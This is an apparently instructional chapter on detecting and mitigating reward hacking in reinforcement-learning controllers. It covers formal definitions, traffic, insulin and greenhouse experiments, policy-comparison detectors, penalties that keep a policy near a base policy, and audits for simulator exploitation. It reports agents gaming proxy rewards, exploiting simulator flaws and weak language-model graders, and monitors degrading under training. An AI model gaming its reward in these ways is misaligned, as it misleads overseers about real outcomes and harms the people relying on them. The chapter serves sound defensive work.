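Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define a property of a pair of rewards, such as a proxy and the true reward. The pair is *hackable* if some change of policy, from π to π′, improves the expected return under one reward and worsens it under the other:

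$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the reverse. This makes the proxy hackable with respect to the owner's reward. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, no set of rooms scores higher than another set that the owner would prefer.

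The second proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot cleans all three rooms on a random 60% of days and nothing on the others. It averages 1.2 points a day under the proxy and 1.8 for the owner. Cleaning just the attic and kitchen every day gives 1 point under the proxy and 2 for the owner. The random policy therefore scores higher under the proxy but is worse for the owner.

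The same construction works on almost any pair of rewards. A random choice between a policy that is best under both rewards and one that is worst under both can match any score in between, depending on the odds. The attic-and-kitchen policy matches a mixture with a 50% chance of the best policy under the proxy and a 67% chance under the true reward, so any mixture between those two beats it on the proxy and loses to it on the true reward. The construction fails only if every policy matches the same mixture under both rewards, so that the rewards rank all policies identically, or if one reward gives every policy the same score. Skalse and colleagues prove that this also holds for policies that randomize each action separately.

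Nearly every proxy is therefore hackable in principle, so an engineer learns little by testing whether a given proxy is hackable. The definition is more useful for comparing two saved policies. If the later policy has a higher proxy return but a worse actual outcome, the team has found a case of hacking. However, the definition doesn't account for severity, so a one-cent loss and a frozen crop both count.

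Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, add a threshold by comparing everything with a *base policy*, which could be the existing controller. First, the proxy R̃ must have a positive correlation r with the true reward R over the states and actions that the base policy visits:

$$r=\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde R-\tilde m}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R-m}{\sigma}\right]>0$$

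Here m and σ are the average and standard deviation of each reward under the base policy. Gaming then means that a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true return than the base policy:

$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)$$

This describes the greenhouse with its sensor beside the heating pipe quite well. The old rules warm the whole greenhouse, so the sensor and the plants warm together and r is high. Short pulses of heat break that link. An engineer can estimate r from the old controller's logs, if there was a thermometer among the plants, and later check whether the plants are colder under the learned controller.

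A poor base policy makes this test easy to pass, and a controller that achieves a tenth of the possible improvement isn't gaming by this definition. Computing the correlation also requires an outcome for every time step. Temperature at the plants can be measured at each step, but a harvest weighed once a season would have to be divided among the steps.

### Nine wrong rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the first systematic experiments on reward gaming in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained policies on nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, COVID-19 response, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They scored the policies on the true reward and repeated the experiments with neural networks of very different sizes.

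| Error in the proxy | Example | Proxies | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong concept | Average speed in place of journey time | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong scope | Speed measured only near a junction | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned less true reward. In four of those, true reward fell suddenly because the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour above a certain network size.

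The clearest case is a highway merge. Cars from a ramp join a busy main road, and a standard model of human driving controls most of them. The learned policy sets the acceleration of a few automated cars, based on the positions and speeds of those cars and the ones just ahead and behind. The true aim includes short journeys for everyone, but the proxy reward uses average speed instead. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the main road slightly. Larger networks kept the automated cars stopped on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars on the main road no longer had to slow down, but the people on the ramp never arrived.

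A hypothetical example shows how average speed can hide a stopped car. If 20 cars all drive at 24 metres per second, the average is 24, and each car covers 3 kilometres in 125 seconds. If 19 cars drive at 30 metres per second and one stands still, the average rises to 28.5. The 19 moving cars each finish 25 seconds sooner, but the stopped car is still waiting an hour later.

Whether a policy is gaming its reward depends on whose objective counts as the true one. In the insulin case, the proxy was the patient's medical risk and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment, including hospital visits. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin, and the total cost rose. Many doctors would call that a better treatment. Laidlaw and colleagues later made health the true reward and cost the proxy, which is a more natural example of gaming.

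Gaming appeared even when the proxy and the true reward had a strong positive correlation. Across whole trajectories, the correlation was negative only for the merge task with average speed as the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation for the same kind of proxy across single steps of human-like driving. A reported correlation therefore means little unless readers know the policy and whether the measurement covers single steps or whole trajectories.

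The sudden changes appeared between separately trained networks of different sizes, not over the course of a single training run. A team that moves to a larger network should therefore repeat its checks, even if the smaller one behaved well. Training time matters too. In a Riverraid case outside the five, where the weight on smooth movement was too small, the true reward rose and then fell as training continued.

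Later evidence suggests that reward gaming usually emerges gradually within a training run. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports that gaming emerged gradually in 67% of cases, suddenly in 24% and intermittently in 9%. Gradual onset gives a team time to react if its measurements can detect the gaming.

### A monitoring procedure

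1. **Choose outcome measures and keep them out of training.** A simulator can report things that the controller's sensors miss, such as the temperature at the plants, or how close the tractor comes to people in its blind spots. At least one measure should also stay out of the choice between policies.
2. **Save the policy at regular intervals.** Test every saved version, or *checkpoint*, on the same weather or traffic, and plot its return beside the outcome measures.
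3. **Compare its actions with those of a trusted policy.** This is a policy that people have examined and found acceptable, even if its performance is only moderate.
4. **Set alarm thresholds before training starts.** Otherwise it is tempting to explain away a bad result when the return looks excellent.
5. **Look at the highest-scoring runs.** A trick may show up there while it is still rare elsewhere. Viewers need a graph of plant temperature for the greenhouse, and a view from above for the tractor.
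6. **Find the cause of each alarm.** Going back to an earlier checkpoint and training again on the same reward will probably lead to the same trick.

In a hypothetical run for the greenhouse, with invented numbers, the old rules return 20 points a night and keep the plants at 18.0 °C. That temperature has a standard deviation of 0.2 °C across repeated sets of test nights. The team sets an alarm for any checkpoint that returns more than 20 points a night while the plants are below 17.4 °C, which is three standard deviations colder than under the old rules.

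| Training steps | Return per night | Plant temperature | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12 | 16.5 °C | Still learning |
| 2 million | 19 | 18.1 °C | Close to the old rules |
| 3 million | 24 | 16.9 °C | Alarm |
| 4 million | 35 | 13.2 °C | Alarm |

Without the plant temperature column, the run appears to improve steadily. The low temperature at one million steps doesn't set off the alarm because the return is also low, which suggests poor learning.

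Thresholds also produce false alarms. With normally distributed noise, a measure falls more than three standard deviations below its average about once in 740 checks. Ten measures at 400 checkpoints require 4,000 checks, so about five false alarms are likely. Retesting each flagged checkpoint on fresh nights removes most of them and takes little extra work.

### Detectors that compare policies

Pan and colleagues also asked whether a program could recognise gaming without access to the true reward. Their detectors run the new policy and, at regular intervals, compare the probabilities it gives to each action with those that a trusted policy would give in the same state. One of the distances they used is

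$$H(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_a\left(\sqrt{P(a)}-\sqrt{Q(a)}\right)^2$$

P and Q are the two sets of probabilities. If the trusted policy opens the heating valve 90% of the time and the new policy opens it 10% of the time, the distance is 0.4. The distance ranges from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies with no action in common. The detector takes either the average distance over the run or the difference between the largest and smallest distances.

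The next table gives the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy above a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Task and error | Problematic policies | Average distance | Range of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, wrong scope | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, wrong concept | 7 of 23 | 55.4% | 71.4% |
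| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID-19, wrong concept | 6 of 13 | 59.5% | 88.1% |

The detector that used average distance did hardly better than guessing on the merging task where larger networks stopped cars on the ramp. A third detector, which used a different distance formula, did slightly worse than guessing on the COVID-19 task. A team wouldn't know in advance which detector suits its problem.

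Even these figures overstate how well the detectors work. One of the three researchers labelled the policies by their true reward, and the tests left out every policy that seemed ambiguous. The bottleneck result depends on only three acceptable policies. Pan and colleagues report the F1 score at whichever threshold works best, rather than false-alarm rates at a fixed threshold. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of problematic policies caught. For the merge with wrong weights, the best F1 is 0.824, the same score a detector would get by flagging all ten policies.

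Comparing actions also has a basic weakness, because a better controller acts differently too. A large distance is a good reason for someone to review the policy, but not enough to reject it.

### Newer detectors

Shihab and colleagues combined six detectors and tested them on 15 environments, including Atari games, simulated robots and small grids. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes by hand, with high agreement. In this set, 78.4% of alarms were correct and the detectors caught 81.7% of the gaming. Another 13,091 episodes took their labels from the detectors themselves, whenever at least three of the six agreed. Shihab and colleagues left these episodes out of their accuracy figures because testing the detectors against their own labels would be circular.

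About 21% of the hand-labelled episodes contained gaming. At that rate, the detectors would catch 174 of 213 cases in 1,000 episodes and raise 48 false alarms. If gaming occurred in only 1% of episodes and the error rates stayed the same, the detectors would catch 8 of 10 cases and raise about 60 false alarms. Three of the 15 environments were built to provoke gaming, so the lower rate may be closer to what a careful team would face.

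The two most useful detectors both need the true reward. One compares it with the proxy, and the other checks for a drop in the correlation between them. Removing either one hurt detection more than removing any of the other four. Once the greenhouse has a thermometer among the plants to measure the true reward, a simple plot of the two rewards may catch much of what the detectors would.

An *evaluator stress test* instead changes something that shouldn't matter and checks whether the score changes. In the greenhouse simulator, the team could move the sensor from the pipe to the middle of the crop and run both policies again. Steady heating still earns 20 points, but the pulsing policy falls from 36 points to −4 because it loses points for using heat and no longer warms the sensor. This test takes little effort to run, but somebody has to think of moving the sensor.

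Research on language models offers some warnings about independent measures. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, models trained with a weak automatic grader made large gains that stronger graders didn't confirm, and they exploited the weak grader more as training continued. Better graders reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The paper also proposes a diagnostic, based on the model's own output probabilities, that detected when a model trained with the weak grader had stopped improving. *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports preliminary experiments in which training against one monitor sometimes made a second monitor less reliable, even though the second wasn't used in training.

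An independent greenhouse thermometer can also give misleading readings if it too hangs near a heating pipe. But neither language-model study tested control tasks, and a diagnostic based on word probabilities may not carry over to valve settings.

The control studies all used simulators, including the insulin experiments, whose patient simulator has US regulatory approval. They show that monitoring can reveal gaming in simulated traffic, patients and robots, but not how often it would do so while a real machine is learning. Monitoring in a simulator also can't reveal a loophole that exists only in the real system.

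### Staying near a base policy

A team can also make gaming less likely by penalizing the policy for moving away from trusted behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues base the penalty on the *occupancy measure* μ, the share of time a policy spends in each combination of state and action, with later steps counted for less. Training then maximises

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{base}})},\qquad \lambda=\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

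The *chi-squared divergence* χ² measures how far the two occupancy measures differ:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{base}})=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{base}}}-1\right]$$

The correlation r determines the strength of the penalty. If both rewards are rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus an error that has mean 0 and standard deviation √(1−r²) under that policy. Changing the policy can raise the average error by at most √(1−r²) times √χ². If the proxy improves by more than that, the true reward must have improved too.

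Suppose the sensor is warm while the plants are cold 1% of the time under the base policy (the old rules) and 80% of the time under the pulsing policy. If we distinguish only this condition from all others, χ² is about 63 and its square root is 7.9. With r = 0.9, the penalty is 3.5 standard deviations of the proxy, which will usually outweigh the gain from pulsing. A policy that raises the share from 1% to 2% has a penalty of only 0.04 standard deviations. The penalty is infinite if a policy visits a condition that the base policy never visits.

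Penalizing differences in actions is simpler than penalizing differences in the states they lead to, but it can miss large differences in those states. If an insulin controller gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step, each action looks similar, yet the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The monitoring procedure can miss this drift too if it compares only actions, so a team should also compare the states that the policies reach.

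Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on traffic and insulin. The scores below are true rewards in thousands, and closer to zero is better.

| Training method | Traffic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with a χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy with a χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

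Without a penalty, the true result was 25 times worse than the base policy's in traffic and 8 times worse in insulin dosing. With the occupancy penalty, the policies achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. However, Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty. A team without the true reward would have to rely on its estimate of r, and might do worse.

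The program can't calculate occupancy exactly in a large system, so it trains a second neural network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. The program uses this network's output to estimate how unusual each state and action is, then subtracts a penalty based on that estimate.

### Preparing for the worst case

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against a range of possible true rewards. At each update, the method finds the reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy and is worst for the current policy, and then improves the policy against it. With the proxy rescaled as before and E[R̃] as its average under the new policy, this amounts to maximising

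$$r\,\mathbb{E}[\tilde R]-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\mathbb{E}[\tilde R]^2}$$

Dividing by r makes the penalty comparable in strength to Laidlaw and colleagues' version, although the quantity under the last square root is slightly different.

| Correlation r | Laidlaw and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.73 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 3.18 |

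The two versions are nearly the same when the proxy is good, but the robust version is much stricter when the proxy is poor. In simulated traffic, insulin dosing and other tasks, the robust version did better in the worst case and remained competitive on the true reward.

Liu and colleagues also found that the earlier method trained its second network too little. The network therefore underestimated how unusual some behaviour was, and policies still reached states the base policy never had. Training the network longer made the original method more robust too. The correlation remains a guess, however. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for insulin.

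### Filtering what the policy learns from

*Modification-considering value learning* needs no trusted policy. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, designed it for algorithms that store past experience and learn from it repeatedly. It begins with a set of experiences that contain no gaming, from which the program learns to predict rewards and long-term returns. When a new experience brings a surprising reward, the program does the following:

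1. It makes two copies of the learner and trains one with the new experience and one without it.
2. It runs both resulting policies and scores them with its current predictions, which it holds fixed.
3. It stores the experience only if including it doesn't lower the score.

In one test, a simulated robot arm could earn 50 extra points by holding still in a small region unrelated to its task. Ordinary training produced a policy that exploited this bonus. With filtering, the trained policy did not collect the bonus and did about as well at the task as a policy trained on the true reward. The same was true in two other simulated robot tasks and four small grid worlds. Filtering made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower on the robot tasks.

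The method blocks new sources of reward that conflict with what the program has already learned to value. It would not protect the greenhouse, because the program's first experiences would teach it that a warm sensor earns a point. It would already expect this reward from the pulses, so it would store them without a check. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend better reward design alongside the filter. Their guarantee assumes that the predicted returns are within some error ε of the true ones. If so, the filter never rejects an experience that would improve the true return by more than 2ε, and always rejects one that would lower it by more than 2ε.

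### The cost to real improvements

Penalising departures from a base policy can also block genuine improvements, because the penalty depends only on how unusual a behaviour is. A new way of saving gas may be as unusual as a trick that games the reward.

The traffic and insulin results suggest that the loss in performance can be small. The loss was larger in the pandemic simulation, where the base policy scored −12.26 and training on the true reward reached −2.65. The best policy with an occupancy penalty scored −10.24, achieving only about a fifth of the possible improvement.

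Opryshko and colleagues tested the objection in their four grid worlds. For each of ten training runs, they took a cautious base policy, a gaming policy and a policy trained on the true reward, and checked whether any penalty strength would rank the policy trained on the true reward first. In one world, no strength worked in any run. In two others, some strength worked in 0 to 60% of runs, depending on the type of penalty and how they made the policies random. In the fourth, the range was 40 to 100%. They only scored finished policies, and training with the penalty might have found a fourth policy that was safe and better than the base. Laidlaw and colleagues did train with the penalty in a version of one of these worlds, and their policy scored 9.17, compared with 5.86 for its base policy.

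The objection holds when the best behaviour is far from anything the base policy does. A team can reduce the penalty by choosing a more varied base policy. Suppose the best greenhouse policy spends all its time in conditions that the old rules produce 1% of the time. With r = 0.9, the penalty is 4.3 standard deviations of the proxy. If the grower varies the old settings within limits that are safe for the crop, so that those conditions occur 10% of the time, the penalty falls to 1.3. The team then has to measure r again on the new data, because the sensor may track the plants' temperature less closely under the new settings.

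## Auditing how a trained controller earns its reward

A finished training run leaves the team with a policy and a high return, but the return doesn't show what the policy does to earn it. An audit splits the return into its components and checks them against the baseline controller and real records. It has seven steps:

1. Log every reward component at every time step, with the actions and measurements.
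2. Run the baseline controller in the same conditions and compare the two, component by component.
3. Sort the actions by operating condition, such as sunlight or slope.
4. Match the units and time scales of simulated scores with those of real records.
5. Recalibrate the simulator against real records, then repeat the first three steps.
6. Score the real records with the same components.
7. Approximate each actuator's behaviour with a decision tree short enough for a grower or driver to read.

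The most complete published greenhouse example is the July 2026 audit by Bie and colleagues. They trained controllers in GreenLight-Gym and used its built-in rules as the baseline. They took their real records from the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, a competition in automatic crop control.

### What a component log shows

In the greenhouse with its sensor beside the heating pipe, a log of each reward component shows why a night of short heat pulses scores higher than one of steady heating.

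| Component | Steady heating | Short pulses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm sensor | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Heating | −20 | −4 | +16 |
| Return | 20 | 36 | +16 |

Holding a greenhouse at 18 °C takes about the same amount of heat whichever program controls the valve. The pulsing policy appears to keep the greenhouse just as warm with a fifth of the heating, which is a good reason to check the sensor.

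The log should also record which program chose each action. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that trained agents to fight battles in the game StarCraft II. The rewards rose, but the agents had only learned to leave the area where they had control, and the game's own program took over and fought for them. A tractor policy could similarly leave difficult turns to its fallback controller and still receive the reward for them.

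### The reward in the greenhouse audit

Bie and colleagues mixed GreenLight-Gym's own reward, which they call native, with a diagnostic reward, the sum of seven named components:

$$r_t=0.7\,r_t^{\text{native}}+0.3\sum_{k=1}^{7}r_{t,k}$$

Heating, vents, lamps and CO2 dosing each have a setting between 0 and 1. Vapour-pressure deficit (VPD) measures how strongly the air dries the leaves.

| Component | Score at each 15-minute step |
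|---|---|
| Temperature comfort | 0.1 at the target temperature, falling to 0 at 5 °C away from it |
| Temperature direction | If more than 1.5 °C too cold, 0.05 × heating − 0.03 × vents. If too warm, the two swap places |
| CO2 direction | Positive for dosing in good light with the vents nearly shut and CO2 below 800 ppm, negative at night or with open vents |
| Humidity | 0.04 for a VPD between 0.5 and 1.2 kPa. Outside that range, the score depends on the vents |
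| Light | 0.02 × lamps on a dim day, −0.02 × lamps at night |
| Screen | Positive for shade in hot sun and insulation at night, negative for shade on a dim day |
| Actuation proxy | A small penalty for heating, CO2 dosing and lamps, adjusted for the weather |

Most of these components reward a way of running the equipment rather than a result, which creates a small loophole. A greenhouse at its target temperature with the heating off scores 0.1 for comfort. One that is 1.6 °C too cold with the heating on full scores 0.068 for comfort and 0.05 for direction, and loses about 0.009 for using the heating. Its total of 0.109 is higher than the warmer greenhouse's score. This may never have affected training, because full heating soon warms most greenhouses and the native reward includes the cost of energy. Still, a team that borrows these components should first check them on a few hand-written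 cases.

All nine 500,000-step training runs beat the rule-based baseline. Three tomato runs on the native reward alone averaged 168.8 points of native reward. With the components added, three tomato runs averaged 169.5 and so did three cucumber runs. The gain for tomatoes is smaller than the variation between runs, so it shows only that the components did not harm training. Beating the baseline was also fairly easy, because each controller only made small corrections to the baseline's actions.

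### Sorting actions by operating condition

An average can hide poor performance in the conditions that matter most. A heating controller may save gas over a winter and still let rooms go cold on the coldest days. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (2024) therefore compares a learned controller with its baseline at each degree of outdoor temperature. It reports carbon emissions, electricity and gas use, deviation from the target temperature, and the number of observations behind each comparison.

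Bie and colleagues grouped CO2 dosing by sunlight level. In one run trained on the native reward alone, the average setting was 0.97 in sunlight above 200 watts per square metre, 0.71 at 100 to 200, and 0.23 below 50. Dosing more in stronger light makes sense because plants need light to use CO2, but a grower would want to know why the controller doses at all in near darkness.

Adding the components increased the difference between day and night dosing in both runs that Bie and colleagues compared, by 0.015 and 0.086. In sunlight of 100 to 200 watts, where the CO2 component should make a real difference, dosing rose in one run and fell slightly in the other. They therefore do not claim that the component reliably changes how the controller responds to light.

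### Matching units and time scales

The simulator scores each component 96 times a day, while the competition records have one row per day. Suppose the simulated and real greenhouses have identical climates, 2 °C from the target all day. Each simulator step scores 0.06 for comfort, so the simulated day totals 5.76, while the real day is scored once and gets 0.06.

Bie and colleagues made this error. Their first comparison showed a gap of about five reward units for temperature comfort, which shrank to between 0.07 and 0.10 once they matched the scales. Without that correction, they might have spent weeks repairing a simulator whose temperatures were roughly right.

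Dividing the daily sum by 96 doesn't fully solve the problem, because if the air is too damp for half the day and too dry for the other half, the daily average can be ideal even though almost every step scores badly. It is safer to average the simulator's temperature and humidity over the day first and then score them once, as Bie and colleagues suggest for future work. Daily records still won't show the bad hours, so the team should get hourly records if it can.

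Timestamps can be wrong too. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examined a neural network that predicts the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The published evaluation code fed each joint command to the network one step late. Singh worked out the correct order from the rows just after a reset, where all 12 commands were exactly zero. In a greenhouse, a logger could cause the same mistake by stamping the vent position at the end of each hour and the temperature at the start.

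Units need similar care because some competition records give heating and CO2 as settings rather than amounts used. You can't tell from a pipe setting of 60 °C how much gas the boiler burned. The actuation component therefore measures how hard the controller works its equipment, which may differ from the energy bill.

### Recalibrating the simulator

To calibrate a simulator, a team replays recorded weather and actions through it and adjusts its parameters until the simulated climate matches the recorded one. Bie and colleagues did this with records from the second competition. They varied 12 parameters, including the greenhouse's height, air leakage and boiler capacity, and tried 24 combinations. The records came in three-day windows, with the first half for choosing parameters and the second for validation. The measure of error was

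$$J=\frac{\text{temperature error}}{5\,^{\circ}\text{C}}+\frac{\text{humidity error}}{20\ \text{points}}+\frac{\text{CO}_2\ \text{error}}{500\ \text{ppm}}$$

where each error is a root-mean-square average. The table shows how much each error fell in validation, and a minus sign means that it rose.

| Greenhouse team | Temperature | Humidity | CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AICU | −0.026 °C | 4.2 points | 113 ppm |
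| Automatoes | −0.828 °C | 6.4 points | 1,759 ppm |
| Digilog | 0.647 °C | 2.2 points | 63 ppm |
| Reference | 0.838 °C | 4.3 points | 91 ppm |
| Published average | 0.184 °C | 4.3 points | 563 ppm |

The published average counts three of the windows twice, because two ways of preparing the data gave identical results. Counting each window once gives averages of 0.158 °C, 4.3 points and 506 ppm. Most of the CO2 improvement comes from the Automatoes window, and the other three average 89 ppm. Temperature error rose in two of the four windows, although the abstract reports no degradation. Both rises stayed within the 1 °C limit set in advance.

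The validation data were also used to filter the candidates, so they were not a fully independent test. Three of the chosen parameters are at the edge of their permitted ranges, including a height of 3 metres for the main compartment. Bie and colleagues caution against treating these values as properties of the real equipment, though the height could be checked by measuring it directly.

Calibrating the simulator changed the results of the audit. Controllers trained in the calibrated simulator earned about 89 points of native reward, while the rules earned about 67. The component reward's slight advantage disappeared, with an average difference of −0.13 points. On average, the simulated component scores moved 17 to 18% closer to those from the real records, but only 62 of 112 individual comparisons improved.

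Four three-day windows can't cover a year of weather. Data are often scarcest where accuracy matters most. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a navigation task in which random movements rarely entered a narrow, windy passage, so the learned simulator predicted the wind there badly. The paper's method found the passage and concentrated further training on it. For a greenhouse, the equivalent might be to collect more records on frosty nights.

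Small errors also accumulate over time. Liu and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, trained a neural network to predict greenhouse climate and lettuce growth. Its predictions were noticeably worse 20 steps ahead than one step ahead, and a growing cycle lasted about 1,000 steps, so they gave up on the network.

### Scoring real records

A reward component is more believable if greenhouses that score well on it also have higher yields. Bie and colleagues scored the records of three competitions and compared each team's score with its rank by yield. The correlation, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.83 for cucumbers, 0.20 for cherry tomatoes and 0.03 for dwarf tomatoes.

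The cucumber result comes from six teams. Six teams can finish in 720 orders, and 42 of those give a correlation at least this strong in either direction, so the p-value is 0.058. Some single components correlated well with yield where the total did not, but with seven components and three competitions, a few strong correlations will appear by chance.

With only six to ten teams per dataset, these correlations can suggest which components to examine next but can't show that the reward measures good growing. Past records also can't show how a learned controller would have run those greenhouses, because they reflect other people's decisions. Bie and colleagues ran all their controllers in simulation and call for greenhouse trials.

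### Approximating each actuator with a decision tree

A decision tree replaces the neural network with a few yes-or-no questions. One branch for the thermal screen might say that if it is night and colder than 5 °C outside, the screen closes. The team records the policy's inputs and actions, fits one tree per actuator, and measures how well the tree reproduces the actions:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_t(a_t-\hat a_t)^2}{\sum_t(a_t-\bar a)^2}$$

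Here a is the policy's action, â is the tree's action and ā is the policy's average action. An R² of 1 means the tree matches the policy perfectly, and an R² of 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average. Bie and colleagues allowed up to four questions in a row, so each tree has at most 16 outcomes.

| Actuator | R², native reward only | R², with components | Most important input, with components |
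|---|---|---|---|
| Heating | 0.734 | 0.762 | Indoor humidity |
| CO2 dosing | 0.753 | 0.764 | VPD |
| Thermal screen | 0.652 | 0.835 | VPD |
| Vents | 0.657 | 0.688 | Outdoor humidity |
| Lamps | 0.631 | 0.838 | Wind speed |
| Blackout screen | 0.592 | 0.750 | Sunlight |

The fit improved most for the lamps and the two screens. This may be partly because the light and screen components directly reward following simple rules. In the calibrated simulator, the advantage disappeared. The average R² was 0.945 with the native reward and 0.943 with the components, and even trees with two questions in a row reached about 0.92. Bie and colleagues conclude that the calibrated simulator pushes both kinds of controller towards simple rules. The trees may also be reproducing the baseline's rules, since every action starts from them.

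A policy that is easy to describe can still be wrong. The lamp tree fits well, but its most important input is wind speed, whereas a grower would expect the lamps to depend on daylight. Wind may vary with daylight in the simulated weather, or the policy may respond to wind itself. The team can find out by changing only the wind in the simulator and checking whether the lamps respond.

A good fit can also hide a rare failure. Suppose a heating valve should be fully open for 500 of 1,000 steps and shut for the rest, but the policy wrongly shuts it for five of the coldest steps. A tree that misses those five steps still has an R² of 0.98, although they add up to 75 minutes without heat on a freezing night. The team should therefore read both the tree and the steps where it disagrees most with the policy.

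### How policies exploit simulator errors

All the steps so far that involve a learned controller depend on a simulator, and a policy can earn a high return from behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which the seekers learned to surf on boxes to reach the hiders, because the simulator let them push themselves along even when their feet were off the ground.

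Singh gives a detailed example of a robot, tested only in simulation. The simulators were trained on 200 seconds of flawless walking with no falls. Policies trained in three of these simulators had predicted returns of 3.8 to 5.1, compared with 2.1 for a policy trained in the original developers' simulator. In a separate physics model of the robot, those three policies fell in every episode, while the fourth fell in 10%. The three simulators almost never predicted a fall, so training in them did little to discourage falling.

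Better predictions didn't solve this. Singh made 18 versions of the original simulator, each adjusted to match the separate physics model. All of them predicted the robot's motion more accurately one and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk. In greenhouse calibration too, a smaller error on recorded data doesn't guarantee a better controller.

A more useful check was to run the original developers' walking policy inside each simulator. The simulators where it performed better tended to be the ones where newly trained policies could walk. All the simulators were versions of one original, so the check may work less well elsewhere. Other teams can easily copy it. For example, a greenhouse team can run its old rules in the simulator and see whether they produce last winter's temperatures and gas bill.

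An error in a model's equations can shape the behaviour a controller learns. In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a soft robotic fish in a simple model of water. Thrust in this model depends only on the tail's speed, which is proportional to stroke size times frequency, so a stroke of 0.5 radians once a second gives the same thrust as a flutter of 0.05 radians ten times a second. Policies with direct control of the motor learned the flutter, which nobody had checked against real water.

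Limiting the motor's speed didn't help, because the policy made its strokes smaller and faster. Maloney and colleagues instead limited the stroke frequency to the range they had measured. Without further training, the controller then steered the fish in a real pool to within 5 cm of 11 of 22 stationary targets. They expect, with some reservations, that the flutter would fail on the real fish.

### Four tests for exploitation

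| Test | What the team does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Second simulator | Runs the unchanged policy in a simulator with different equations | Errors that both simulators share |
| Perturbed physics | Varies masses, heat losses and delays within plausible ranges | Errors in the equations |
| Withheld sensors | Removes inputs that the real system lacks, then real inputs one at a time | Errors in modelling the sensors that remain |
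| Replay of logged actions | Feeds recorded actions to the simulator and compares the results with the records | Actions that the old controller never took |

When a trained controller is tested in a second simulator, the baseline controller should run there first, since a failure may come from the simulator rather than the controller. Morgenstein (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, notes that parameters measured for one simulator may not suit another. Before using a second physics model, Singh required the developers' own policy to walk in it, and the policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes.

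Maloney and colleagues varied the water's coefficients by 20% during training. That alone would not expose the flutter, because fast and slow strokes would still give equal thrust at every setting. The range of variation can also help set operating limits. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), a study of a fusion device, treats the range of conditions varied in training as the range in which the controller is robust, and reports less precise control outside it.

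Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that trained inside a neural network's imitation of Doom and had access to the network's internal memory. It learned to make the monsters' fireballs vanish by moving in a certain way, which is impossible in the real game. The fish controller received only what its hardware could measure, so it had no such access to its simulator's internal state.

**Replay of logged actions.** Singh's second physics model followed the recorded motion well for about half a second. After two seconds, it was less accurate than assuming that the robot hadn't moved. But the developers' policy still walked in that model, probably because a controller corrects small errors as it goes and a replay can't. The team should also measure how far the new policy strays from the recorded conditions. By Singh's measure, the failed policies strayed 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recordings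 as the developers' policy did.

If a result looks physically impossible, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests checking whether a scripted policy can reproduce it. For the greenhouse, the script could be ten lines of code that pulse the heating. If it achieves the same saving, the team has a simple test case for finding the error.

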